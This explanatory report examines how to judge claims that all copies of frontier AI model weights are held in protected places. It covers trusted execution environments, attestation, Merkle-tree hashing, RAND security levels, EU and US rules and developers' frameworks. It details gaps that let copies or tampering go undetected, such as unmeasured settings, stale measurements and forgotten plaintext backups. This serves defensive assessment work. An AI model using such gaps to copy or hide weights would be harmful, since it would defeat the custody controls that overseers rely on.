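# Copies of frontier model weights outside trusted execution environments: how to judge a custody claim

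## Background: model weights, their copies and trusted execution environments

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A large language model consists almost entirely of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, called the architecture, and the billions or trillions of weights those operations use. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, therefore guard the weights against theft and increasingly run the models inside trusted execution environments. These are parts of a computer that the hardware seals off even from the people who operate the machine. The hardware can also issue signed evidence of which code runs there, which an outsider can check, but that evidence covers only one machine. The same weights are also stored in training clusters,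 saved checkpoints, backups and researchers' test setups, usually unencrypted while anyone is using them. A developer who claims to control a model is making a claim about all of these places.

### Why a copy is as good as the original

In this report, a copy is any stored or loaded data from which someone could run the model or closely rebuild it. This includes the final weight file, checkpoints from late in training, and fine-tuned or compressed versions.

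*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the weights deserve more protection than other parts of a model because they condense everything that went into training: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that work and expense. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The architecture is much less information than the weights, and the thief might infer it from their structure.

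A thief who copies a model's weights also escapes safeguards that are separate from the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own document, the public model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but broader coverage by classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

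A developer also cannot recall a copy of the weights. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites press reports about a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Developers likewise lose control of weights they publish deliberately, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

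The size of a copy follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 2 bytes (16 bits), takes up 2 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, a common form of compression that loses some accuracy, reduces this to 0.5 terabytes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, or from under one terabyte to several at 2 bytes each. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice. Still, either version of the trillion-parameter model fits on one consumer solid-state drive, and an assessor who looks only for 2-terabyte files will miss the compressed one.

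### Encryption and the need for plaintext

Encryption turns data into a form that is useless without a key. Unencrypted data is called plaintext, and anyone who reaches the memory or disk holding it can read it. Data can be at rest (on a disk or tape), in transit (crossing a network) or in use (in memory and processors during a computation). Encryption at rest and in transit is routine. RAND expects best-effort encryption of stored weights even at its lowest security level, and encryption in transit at the next level up.

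Data in use are harder to protect. To produce each token, a language model multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of weights. In its simplest form, a layer of the network computes *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the incoming list and *W* the table. This requires the actual values of *W*, because ordinary encryption turns them into random-looking bits, and multiplying those by *x* gives a meaningless result. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, would avoid this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that inference (running a trained model) requires. Plaintext weights must therefore exist somewhere whenever the model runs, though a developer can change who is able to reach them.

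### Trusted execution environments and the keys that open them

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the operating system, the machine's operator and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, describes the usual mechanism: an encryption engine encrypts data on the way into memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. A TEE also disables debugging tools that an administrator could use to watch a program run. Intel, AMD and Amazon all offer TEEs for ordinary processors. Large models, however, run on accelerators, which are separate chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), so the protected area has to include these too. Nvidia's H100 GPU has this protection built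 in. It receives encrypted data and decrypts them in its own private memory. Other designs connect an unprotected accelerator to a TEE on the main processor, so weights travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines confidential computing as protecting data while it is being processed, by using a TEE that can prove what it runs. RAND's guide also uses the term for protecting data at rest and in transit. The narrower definition is more useful to an assessor, because disk and network encryption are ordinary practice and do not protect the weights while they are readable in memory.

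Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about which code runs in a TEE and in which configuration. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings, and signs it with a key anchored in the hardware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. A recipient can verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of code they have reviewed. An attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so it cannot rule out a copy of the weights on another machine. Writing on AI governance, including RAND's guide, also uses "attestation" more loosely for assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which hardware attestation does not provide.

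A key management system (KMS) is a service that holds decryption keys and releases or uses them only under set conditions. Developers commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which never leaves the KMS, encrypts the data key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the benefit is that access depends on permission under a written policy, which can require a valid attestation, rather than on knowing a secret. They also advise logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights, which gives an assessor a record of when the encrypted file was opened.

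In their reference design, a server loads encrypted weights like this:

1. The weights lie in cloud storage as an encrypted file. The server fetches the file but cannot read it.
2. The server starts a TEE containing a loader program, and the hardware measures that program.
3. The loader sends the KMS an attestation, along with a public key that it has just generated.
4. The KMS checks the attestation. If the measurement matches the approved program, the KMS encrypts the data key with the loader's public key and sends it back. Only the loader can decrypt the reply.
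5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and the model begins to answer requests.

An administrator who copies the storage bucket or reads the server's memory from outside the TEE gets ciphertext. But someone had to encrypt the plaintext weights before step 1. If training and fine-tuning took place outside a TEE, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume they normally do, the developer's own storage first held readable weights. For the riskiest models, they suggest either destroying that plaintext once the encrypted version exists or moving training into a TEE. They don't detail either option because their paper covers only inference, but they caution that an insecure backup may defeat the whole arrangement.

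### One model from training to retirement

Copies arise at every stage of a model's life, mostly because the work requires them.

| Stage | Where copies arise |
|---|---|
| Training | In the memory of the accelerators that share the run, each holding some or all of the weights |
| Checkpoints | In files saved at intervals so that training can resume after a failure, and in backups of those files |
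| Fine-tuning | In the starting copy that each run loads and the altered model that it leaves behind |
| Evaluation | On test machines inside the company, and sometimes with outside testers |
| Deployment | On every group of servers that runs the model, including those of cloud partners and customers |
| Retirement | In archives, old backups and drives that leave the data center |

Few of these copies correspond to a product the public has heard of. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release. One of them, called Model 2, appeared in its August risk report. An assessor who starts from the developer's list of released models would miss such versions, although some may be more capable than anything on sale.

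RAND sorts the places where weights need protection slightly differently, into five environments: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access through an interface, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organization runs the model itself. In the research environment, people constantly change the model and the code around it, while the loader in a TEE can stay the same for months.

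### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft standard

RAND's report also defined the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that developers and governments now use to discuss weight security. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system could likely stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways of stealing weights.

| Level | Attackers that the system can likely thwart |
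|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

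RAND lists surplus copies as a separate attack route because a thief can take a less protected copy even where security is otherwise comprehensive. Its SL2 measures therefore include monitoring copies of the weights across the organization's network and gathering them onto a limited number of controlled systems, a step that RAND calls a prerequisite for many other forms of security. Confidential computing is added only at SL4. A developer with excellent TEEs but a poor record of its copies has adopted an SL4 measure before completing those for SL2.

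In a 2024 report, RAND considered SL5 unattainable with the means of the time. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national program to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators to work on the engineering. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists a technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes as planned outputs.

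A first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft places every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated zone within a network that has no outside connections. This includes systems used for training, fine-tuning, inference and research into the model's internals. The weights are still unencrypted in the accelerators during computation, so the draft calls for chips that resist physical tampering.

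Current practice falls well short of this. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said they were "not even fully" there. Anthropic acknowledged in an August report that its defenses were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers. These are second-hand summaries of assessments, and a company's overall level does not show how well it keeps track of copies. Even so, they give an assessor enough reason not to dismiss theft by a capable state as a remote possibility.

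### The assessor's question

A custody claim is a developer's claim that every copy of a model's weights is in a known, permitted and protected place. The outside assessor who has to judge it may be a regulator with legal power to demand records, an auditor whose access depends on a contract with the developer, or an evaluator embedded in the company with access close to an employee's.

Judging a custody claim starts with the inventory, the developer's register of all devices and locations that hold copies of the weights. The assessor must establish whether the listed copies are protected as the developer describes, and attestations, key logs and inspections can provide much of the evidence. The assessor must also ask whether any copy is missing from the inventory through oversight, theft or concealment. No device can attest that there are no other copies. Evidence of that comes from searching,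 and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find an undeclared copy if one existed.

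## Pinning down the claim: what developers and rules promise about copies

Companies rarely state a custody claim outright. They publish statements about encryption, access controls and attested servers, and an assessor first has to work out which copies, versions and attackers those statements cover. The table lists four possible claims from weakest to strongest, and each includes the ones above it.

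| Claim | What the developer asserts | Example of a fact that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving claim | It protects the weights on the servers that answer users' requests | One group of inference servers runs outside a TEE |
| Known-copies claim | It protects every copy in its inventory | A listed backup is unencrypted |
| Completeness claim | Its inventory lists every copy on its own and its partners' systems | A forgotten copy sits on a workstation |
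| History claim | No copy has ever left those systems | A former employee once took a checkpoint home |

Suppose a developer serves a model only from attested TEEs and encrypts its listed backups, but has forgotten a compressed version on a researcher's workstation. The serving and known-copies claims are true, but the completeness claim is false. If a contractor also took a checkpoint from the company without permission two years ago, the history claim is false too, and improving security now cannot change that.

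A custody claim requires the completeness claim. It also requires something very close to the history claim, because nobody can confirm that a thief has deleted a stolen file.

### What counts as a copy

All four claims depend on what the developer counts, and some cases are not obvious.

Engineers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original table of weights *W* alone and training a small correction, which is the product of two narrow tables *B* and *A*. They can later merge the correction into the original:

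*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows high, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The correction alone is not a copy, since nobody can run the model from it. The merged table *W′*, which is as large as the original, is a copy. Anyone who also has *B* and *A* can subtract their product from *W′* to recover *W*, apart from rounding errors. But *W′* has a different file hash, so an inventory based only on file hashes will miss it.

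The same goes for compressed versions, which still run but have new hashes. A smaller model trained only on the original's answers is different because it was not built from the weights and cannot be used to rebuild the original, though it may have many of the same abilities.

Developers also split large models into pieces called shards, spread over many files or accelerators. If a 2-terabyte model is split into 64 equal shards, each is about 31 gigabytes and cannot run alone. But a thief with 63 of them may be able to retrain the missing part for much less than the original training cost. It makes sense to list every shard as part of a copy, and to ask whether any one person or system can reach the full set.

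Intermediate checkpoints range from nearly worthless in the first days of training to almost the finished model in the last, with no natural point at which they start to count as copies. The assessor and the developer could agree to count a checkpoint once its measured capabilities would call for protection in a finished model. Checkpoints from before safety training and "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with requests that the released model would refuse, deserve particular attention because a thief would have fewer safeguards to remove.

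### The EU Code of Practice

The most specific public rule on copies comes from the EU. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary and lists its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one that deals with weights.

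*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies the security duty throughout a model's life, including development before release, until the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. A developer who relies on deletion is in effect making a completeness claim, since one forgotten backup means the weights still exist. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The duty can therefore lapse for an older model while copies of it remain in the archives, so an assessor should not expect a full record of every model the company ever trained.

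Appendix 4.2 of the chapter covers "unreleased model parameters" (parameters is another word for weights). It sets six objectives and names a measure for each.

| Objective | Named measure |
|---|---|
| Accountability over all copies of stored weights | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations where weights are stored |
| No unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
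| No unauthorized access in transport or at rest | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a chip that guards keys) |
| No unauthorized access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only to non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off |
| No unauthorized access during use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", in attested, hardware-based TEEs |
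| No unauthorized physical access | Entry to data centers and other sensitive workplaces for required staff only, with regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices |

The registry is close to the inventory an assessor needs, but it lists devices and locations rather than copies, so a single entry for a storage cluster could represent one checkpoint or three hundred. It covers stored weights, so it may omit a copy that exists only in an accelerator's memory. Appendix 4 does not define a copy either. Its plain wording covers shards, because they consist of model parameters. Signatories also agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which favors including merged and compressed versions.

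The alerts also leave a gap, because they respond to copying onto unmanaged devices, which the company's IT staff do not administer. A second copy on a managed research server sets off no alert and appears in the registry only if somebody enters it. The rule on temporary storage is easier to check, because a plaintext weight file on a server's solid-state drive conflicts with it even if the file is there for only an hour.

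The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (Samwald et al.) lets signatories replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, and phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. A company could comply without a registry if it had some other way to account for all copies. It would then have to justify the substitute in its Model Report, which goes to the EU's AI Office around the time a model reaches the market. A company does not have to file a report for a model it uses only internally. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets a developer who runs a model on ordinary servers argue that confidential computing was not yet appropriate.

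Outside checking is also conditional. Appendix 4.5 provides for independent validation of security "if internal expertise is inadequate", through regular external reviews "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The company initially decides whether its own expertise is adequate. The appendix also lists frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) and periodic integrity tests of staff. If an outside review takes place, the Model Report must include any available report of it, subject to confidentiality. An assessor at the AI Office can ask for that document and ask whether the reviewers searched for copies or only tested the defenses around copies they already knew about.

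The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. A report of stolen weights would refute the history claim, but the absence of reports supports it only weakly, because a company can report only the breaches it has noticed.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. A missing registry entry would therefore be evidence of inadequate protection rather than an offense in itself.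 The power to demand information may matter more to an assessor than the fines, because the AI Office can use it to obtain the registry.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security or require developers to list copies of their weights. Anthropic endorsed the law and praised the flexibility it gives developers in implementing their safety measures.

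According to Anthropic's summary of the law, developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days and confidentially disclose summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have a copy stolen and not have to report it to the state until someone is hurt or killed.

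The same summary mentions monetary penalties for developers who break the commitments in their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows the California model and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Each state's power to enforce limits on copies therefore depends largely on what the developer chose to write in its framework.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

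Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections for weights, named after a level on its own safety scale. Only the industry-wide recommendations include security at roughly RAND's SL4 and controls that would bind even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, so an assessor should not read the SL4 passage as a promise.

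The plan does not specify which attackers the ASL-3 protections should stop, so the assessor has to consult earlier documents. When Anthropic activated the protections in 2025, it described more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, including two-person approval for access to weights and a preliminary egress limit. The policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that a revision of May 14, 2025 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or any state-compromised insiders. Before that, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

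That change affects copies held by partners. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy's list of attackers in scope, which includes criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The post argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which matters because Anthropic relies on cloud partners. A reply from Anthropic's side cited the May 14 revision to argue that the scenario was out of scope, and the discussion touched on how broadly the policy defined an insider. If a cloud provider's staff count as insiders, the policy promises little protection against a sophisticated attempt by the provider to steal the copies in its own data centers.

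Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all publicly deployed models. They cover models in internal use only if the company has determined that these could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in an earlier report. The reports can therefore omit exploratory versions that Anthropic trains but never releases, as well as checkpoints that nobody is running. Once AI can automate the company's research, Anthropic intends to keep comprehensive central logs of all critical AI development activities, which would help an assessor a good deal.

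OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, with the new laws in mind. The framework lists encryption at rest and in transit, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person, detailed logging and inspections of hosting sites. It also lists screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity to protect against insiders. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so OpenAI may have a registry or use confidential computing, but it does not publicly commit to either in the framework. The framework also does not specify which attackers it is meant to stop. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight.

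OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and broader safety policy, applies earlier in development. Once a model crosses the policy's "Critical" capability threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI determined in August 2026 that an upcoming system, Astra, might have crossed that threshold in cybersecurity, and it announced that it was rewriting the policy. An assessor therefore needs to establish which version applied on the date of the claim. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy's second version, had asked OpenAI to state which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, but the May 2026 framework does not specify this.

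Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, is more explicit about attackers. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate such research, with the proviso that the whole field must adopt level 4. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with strong cyberattack skills, but considers still higher security for it probably not worth the harm to innovation.

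According to a footnote in that framework, Google DeepMind aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles, not with RAND's concrete measures. Monitoring copies and gathering them onto a few systems are such measures, so a model could meet level 2+ without either. The company can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges the security adequate, for example because its measures match those others apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new level but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

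### Placing each promise among the four claims

| Rule or framework | Claim it amounts to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 4.2 | Completeness, for stored weights | The developer keeps the registry, and outside review is conditional |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None directly; the developer's own framework decides | No minimum level of security |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known copies | ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders |
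| OpenAI, May 2026 | Known copies | No stated attackers |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Known copies | No fixed measures for tracking copies |

Nothing in the table amounts to the history claim. The companies' own frameworks do not promise completeness either, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU Code, which sets completeness as an objective. An assessor can therefore ask each company for the registry or, if there is none, for the written justification of what it uses instead.

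RAND's advice to centralize copies on a limited number of controlled systems makes the completeness claim easier to test. Suppose a company allows weights on only 20 storage systems. Any weight file on its other 5,000 machines is then a violation, so a search only has to establish whether such a file exists. If hundreds of research servers are allowed to hold weights, an unlisted copy looks much like a permitted one, and somebody has to investigate each file.

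Before examining any evidence, the assessor should ask the developer to put the claim in writing. The statement should give a date, identify the model and all versions derived from it, and explain how the developer counts shards and checkpoints. It should also list the partners' systems it includes, the attackers it excludes, and any known exceptions. If the developer will sign only for the servers that answer users' requests, the assessor is judging a serving claim, regardless of what the company has published about its security in general.

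## Reading an attestation: what it proves and why it cannot exclude another copy

A developer can back a serving claim with unusually good evidence. Each server that answers users' requests can produce an attestation, which an assessor can check without taking the word of the developer or the cloud provider. But the same attestations cannot establish a custody claim, because they cannot exclude another copy of the weights elsewhere.

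### From boot to signed statement

The usual vocabulary comes from the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The party that checks an attestation is the verifier, and the measurements it expects to see are reference values. In a custody assessment, the assessor acts as verifier. The exchange has five steps:

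1. The server starts up. Each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the bootloader to the operating system's kernel. The hardware keeps the result in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. This is called measured boot.
2. The assessor sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that nobody has used before. Without it, the server could replay an old attestation from before someone changed the software.
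3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The GPUs sign attestations of their own, which the server can bundle with the processor's.
4. The assessor checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the chip's manufacturer, confirms that the nonce is the one just sent, and compares the measurement with the reference value.
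5. Separately, the KMS makes the same checks before it releases the key to the weights. It does this when the server loads the model, which may be weeks before the assessor asks for anything.

The register in step 1 works like a chain:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so a tampered bootloader changes the final result even if everything after it is genuine. For virtual machines that run as TEEs, the hardware also hashes the machine's initial memory at launch. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give a compact formula for step 3:

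attestation = Sign(hardware key; Hash(code), nonce)

The comparison in step 4 is only as reliable as the reference value. If the server's source code is public and compiling it always gives an identical file, the assessor can compute that value independently. If the code is secret, someone else has to supply the value, and in a custody assessment that is usually the developer under assessment. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier then learns only that something with this measurement is running, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does.

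Pattern Labs and Anthropic would let every party with data at stake read the source code of the program in the TEE and either compile it independently or use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source. Imamura proposes a way to keep the code secret. One TEE compiles the source and another runs automated audits on it, and each signs its result together with a hash of the same source. The assessor can then link the running program to the audit results without seeing the program or its source. A prototype ran a security scanner on Python code inside an Intel TEE. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and present only the favorable ones, so an assessor should specify the required audit in advance.

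A correct measurement can also leave out something important. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes this as perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. It cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed the danger of unmeasured settings that affect a program's behavior, such as feature flags and environment variables. Suppose a setting makes a server write its memory, including plaintext weights, to disk after a crash. If the measurement does not cover that setting, it is the same whether the setting is on or off. The assessor should also confirm that the TEE is not in debug mode, which lets an administrator watch the program run.

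### Tying the weights to the attestation

The steps above don't identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains nothing specific to one model, so the same program, with the same measurement, could serve a frontier model or a toy model. The hardware measures what is loaded at launch, and the server reads the weights from disk only afterward.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, describes a solution that borrows a technique Android phones use to detect tampering with their system software. It has three parts:

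- Before deployment, a tool divides the weight files into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single 32-byte "root hash" remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A change to any block changes the root hash.
- The operator puts the root hash into the startup settings of the server's kernel. The hardware measures those settings at launch, so the attestation now covers the root hash too.
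- Whenever the server reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes the block and checks it against the tree. If the block doesn't match, the read fails and the model cannot load.

The checks add modest overhead. Each 4-kilobyte block needs a 32-byte hash, which adds about 0.8% to the size of the files, or about 16 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. In Tinfoil's tests, loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the checks. They have no effect on speed once the weights are in GPU memory.

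Anyone can compute the root hash from a public model's weights and check whether it matches. If the weights are secret, users can only tell whether the model has changed since they last checked. To learn which model the hash belongs to, an assessor must watch the developer compute it from the weight files or have a trusted program compute it. Otherwise the developer could serve one model and tell the assessor that the hash belongs to another.

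Gloria Z also warns about homemade hashing schemes. If the scheme doesn't fix the order of the weights, perhaps because the developer wants to hide the architecture, two models that behave very differently could share a hash. An assessor should ask exactly what went into the hash.

### What the assessor knows, and for what moment

Suppose a server starts on November 3 and loads its weights ten minutes later. On November 24, the assessor sends a nonce at 10:00:00 and receives a valid attestation at 10:00:02.

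| Time | Event | What the attestation shows |
|---|---|---|
| November 3 | The server starts | Which code and settings it started with |
| Ten minutes later | It loads the weights | Only that the measured code would have rejected weights with a different hash |
| November 24, between 10:00:00 and 10:00:02 | The hardware signs | That the signature is new |
| After 10:00:02 | The server keeps running | Nothing |

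The signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement is three weeks old. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, explains that a new nonce forces the hardware to sign again, but not to measure everything again. The assessor may not learn how old the measurement is, since many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own. The draft also notes that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

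An attacker who took over the kernel on November 10 could have altered programs or settings without changing the startup measurement. Some systems narrow this gap by also using a hardware-protected register to log a hash of each file the server opens while running. A hundred attestations in a day may all contain the same measurement from November 3, so asking more often may not help much. The assessor could instead ask for a restart, which forces a new measurement.

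If all the checks succeed, the assessor can say that a genuine TEE that had started with code *c* signed the nonce within those two seconds, and that code *c* accepts only weights with hash *h*. To show that the server has loaded the weights, the assessor needs other evidence, such as the KMS log or an answer from the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Frontier models are too large for a single TEE, so the assessor has to collect attestations from every machine that runs part of the model.

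### Two developers with the same evidence

A custody claim is a different kind of statement:

- Attestation: there is an environment that runs code *c* on weights with hash *h*.
- Custody: every copy of the model, wherever it is, is in a known, permitted and protected place.

Attestations from 10,000 servers show that 10,000 trusted execution environments exist. To conclude from this that the custody claim is true, the assessor would have to assume that no copies exist elsewhere, which is what the developer has to show.

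Gloria Z points out that an auditor can verify one virtual machine while the same hardware runs another that uses a different model or skips all monitoring. The two are isolated from each other, so an attestation from one cannot rule out the other. Her concern is undeclared computation. She roughly estimates that 1% of a data center with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a proposed AI treaty. Stored copies of weights are even harder to detect, because they use no computing power, so even a perfect record of what every GPU was doing would miss them.

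Two hypothetical developers have the same model, servers and attested code. Developer A encrypts the finished weights and destroys the plaintext. Developer B does the same, but an engineer first copies the plaintext to an ordinary drive and stores the drive in a cabinet.

The assessor examines both developers. An attestation depends on the code, the settings, the root hash, the nonce and the hardware's key, none of which depends on what is in the cabinet. A and B therefore produce the same evidence, apart from random differences such as the nonces. Even the KMS logs match, because the engineer copied the file before it was encrypted and never needed the key. An assessor who relies only on this evidence must either clear both developers or accuse both. More attestations or better analysis cannot change this.

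Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, expresses the same result in numbers:

odds of a hidden copy after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence with a hidden copy ÷ chance without one)

The two chances are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An assessor who initially gave a 20% chance to a copy like B's existing should still give it 20% after seeing 10,000 valid attestations.

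A developer's use of attestation could reasonably lower the assessor's estimate somewhat, because companies that build attested servers may also keep better records. But the company's records and its procedures for deleting files would be much better evidence of its habits than a signature from a chip. The thought experiment also concerns copies made from plaintext. Someone who decrypts the stored file later has to get the key from the KMS, which may log the request. The argument would be much weaker if the weights had been created inside a TEE and had never left it unencrypted, since the engineer would have had no plaintext file to copy.

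The same problem arises in cryptographic research on deletion. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that a server cannot prove that it kept no secret backup, because copying ordinary data leaves no detectable trace. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (Kundu and Tan, 2020) states that a certificate of deletion for ordinary data can show at most that one copy is gone. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) therefore assumes that whoever holds the data is honest, and describes this assumption as necessary unless the holder has a quantum memory.

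Quantum physics offers the exception because nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses this to let a recipient prove deletion. The sender encodes an encrypted message in quantum states, and the recipient can produce a valid certificate only by measuring them in a way that destroys the message. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) aims to let customers without quantum equipment use such schemes with a quantum server. These schemes don't help with model weights because they verify deletion by a recipient who has never seen the plaintext, whereas a developer has had the weights as ordinary data since training began.

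### Why matching hashes and auditing code don't close the gap

An assessor who knows the hash *h* could search the developer's other systems for matching files, but finding none would rule out very little. The search finds only exact duplicates, since fine-tuned and compressed copies have different hashes. With Tinfoil's method, the root hash also depends on how the tool packs the files into a disk image, so even the original weight files in an ordinary folder would not match it. The assessor would need separate hashes of the individual files to find those.

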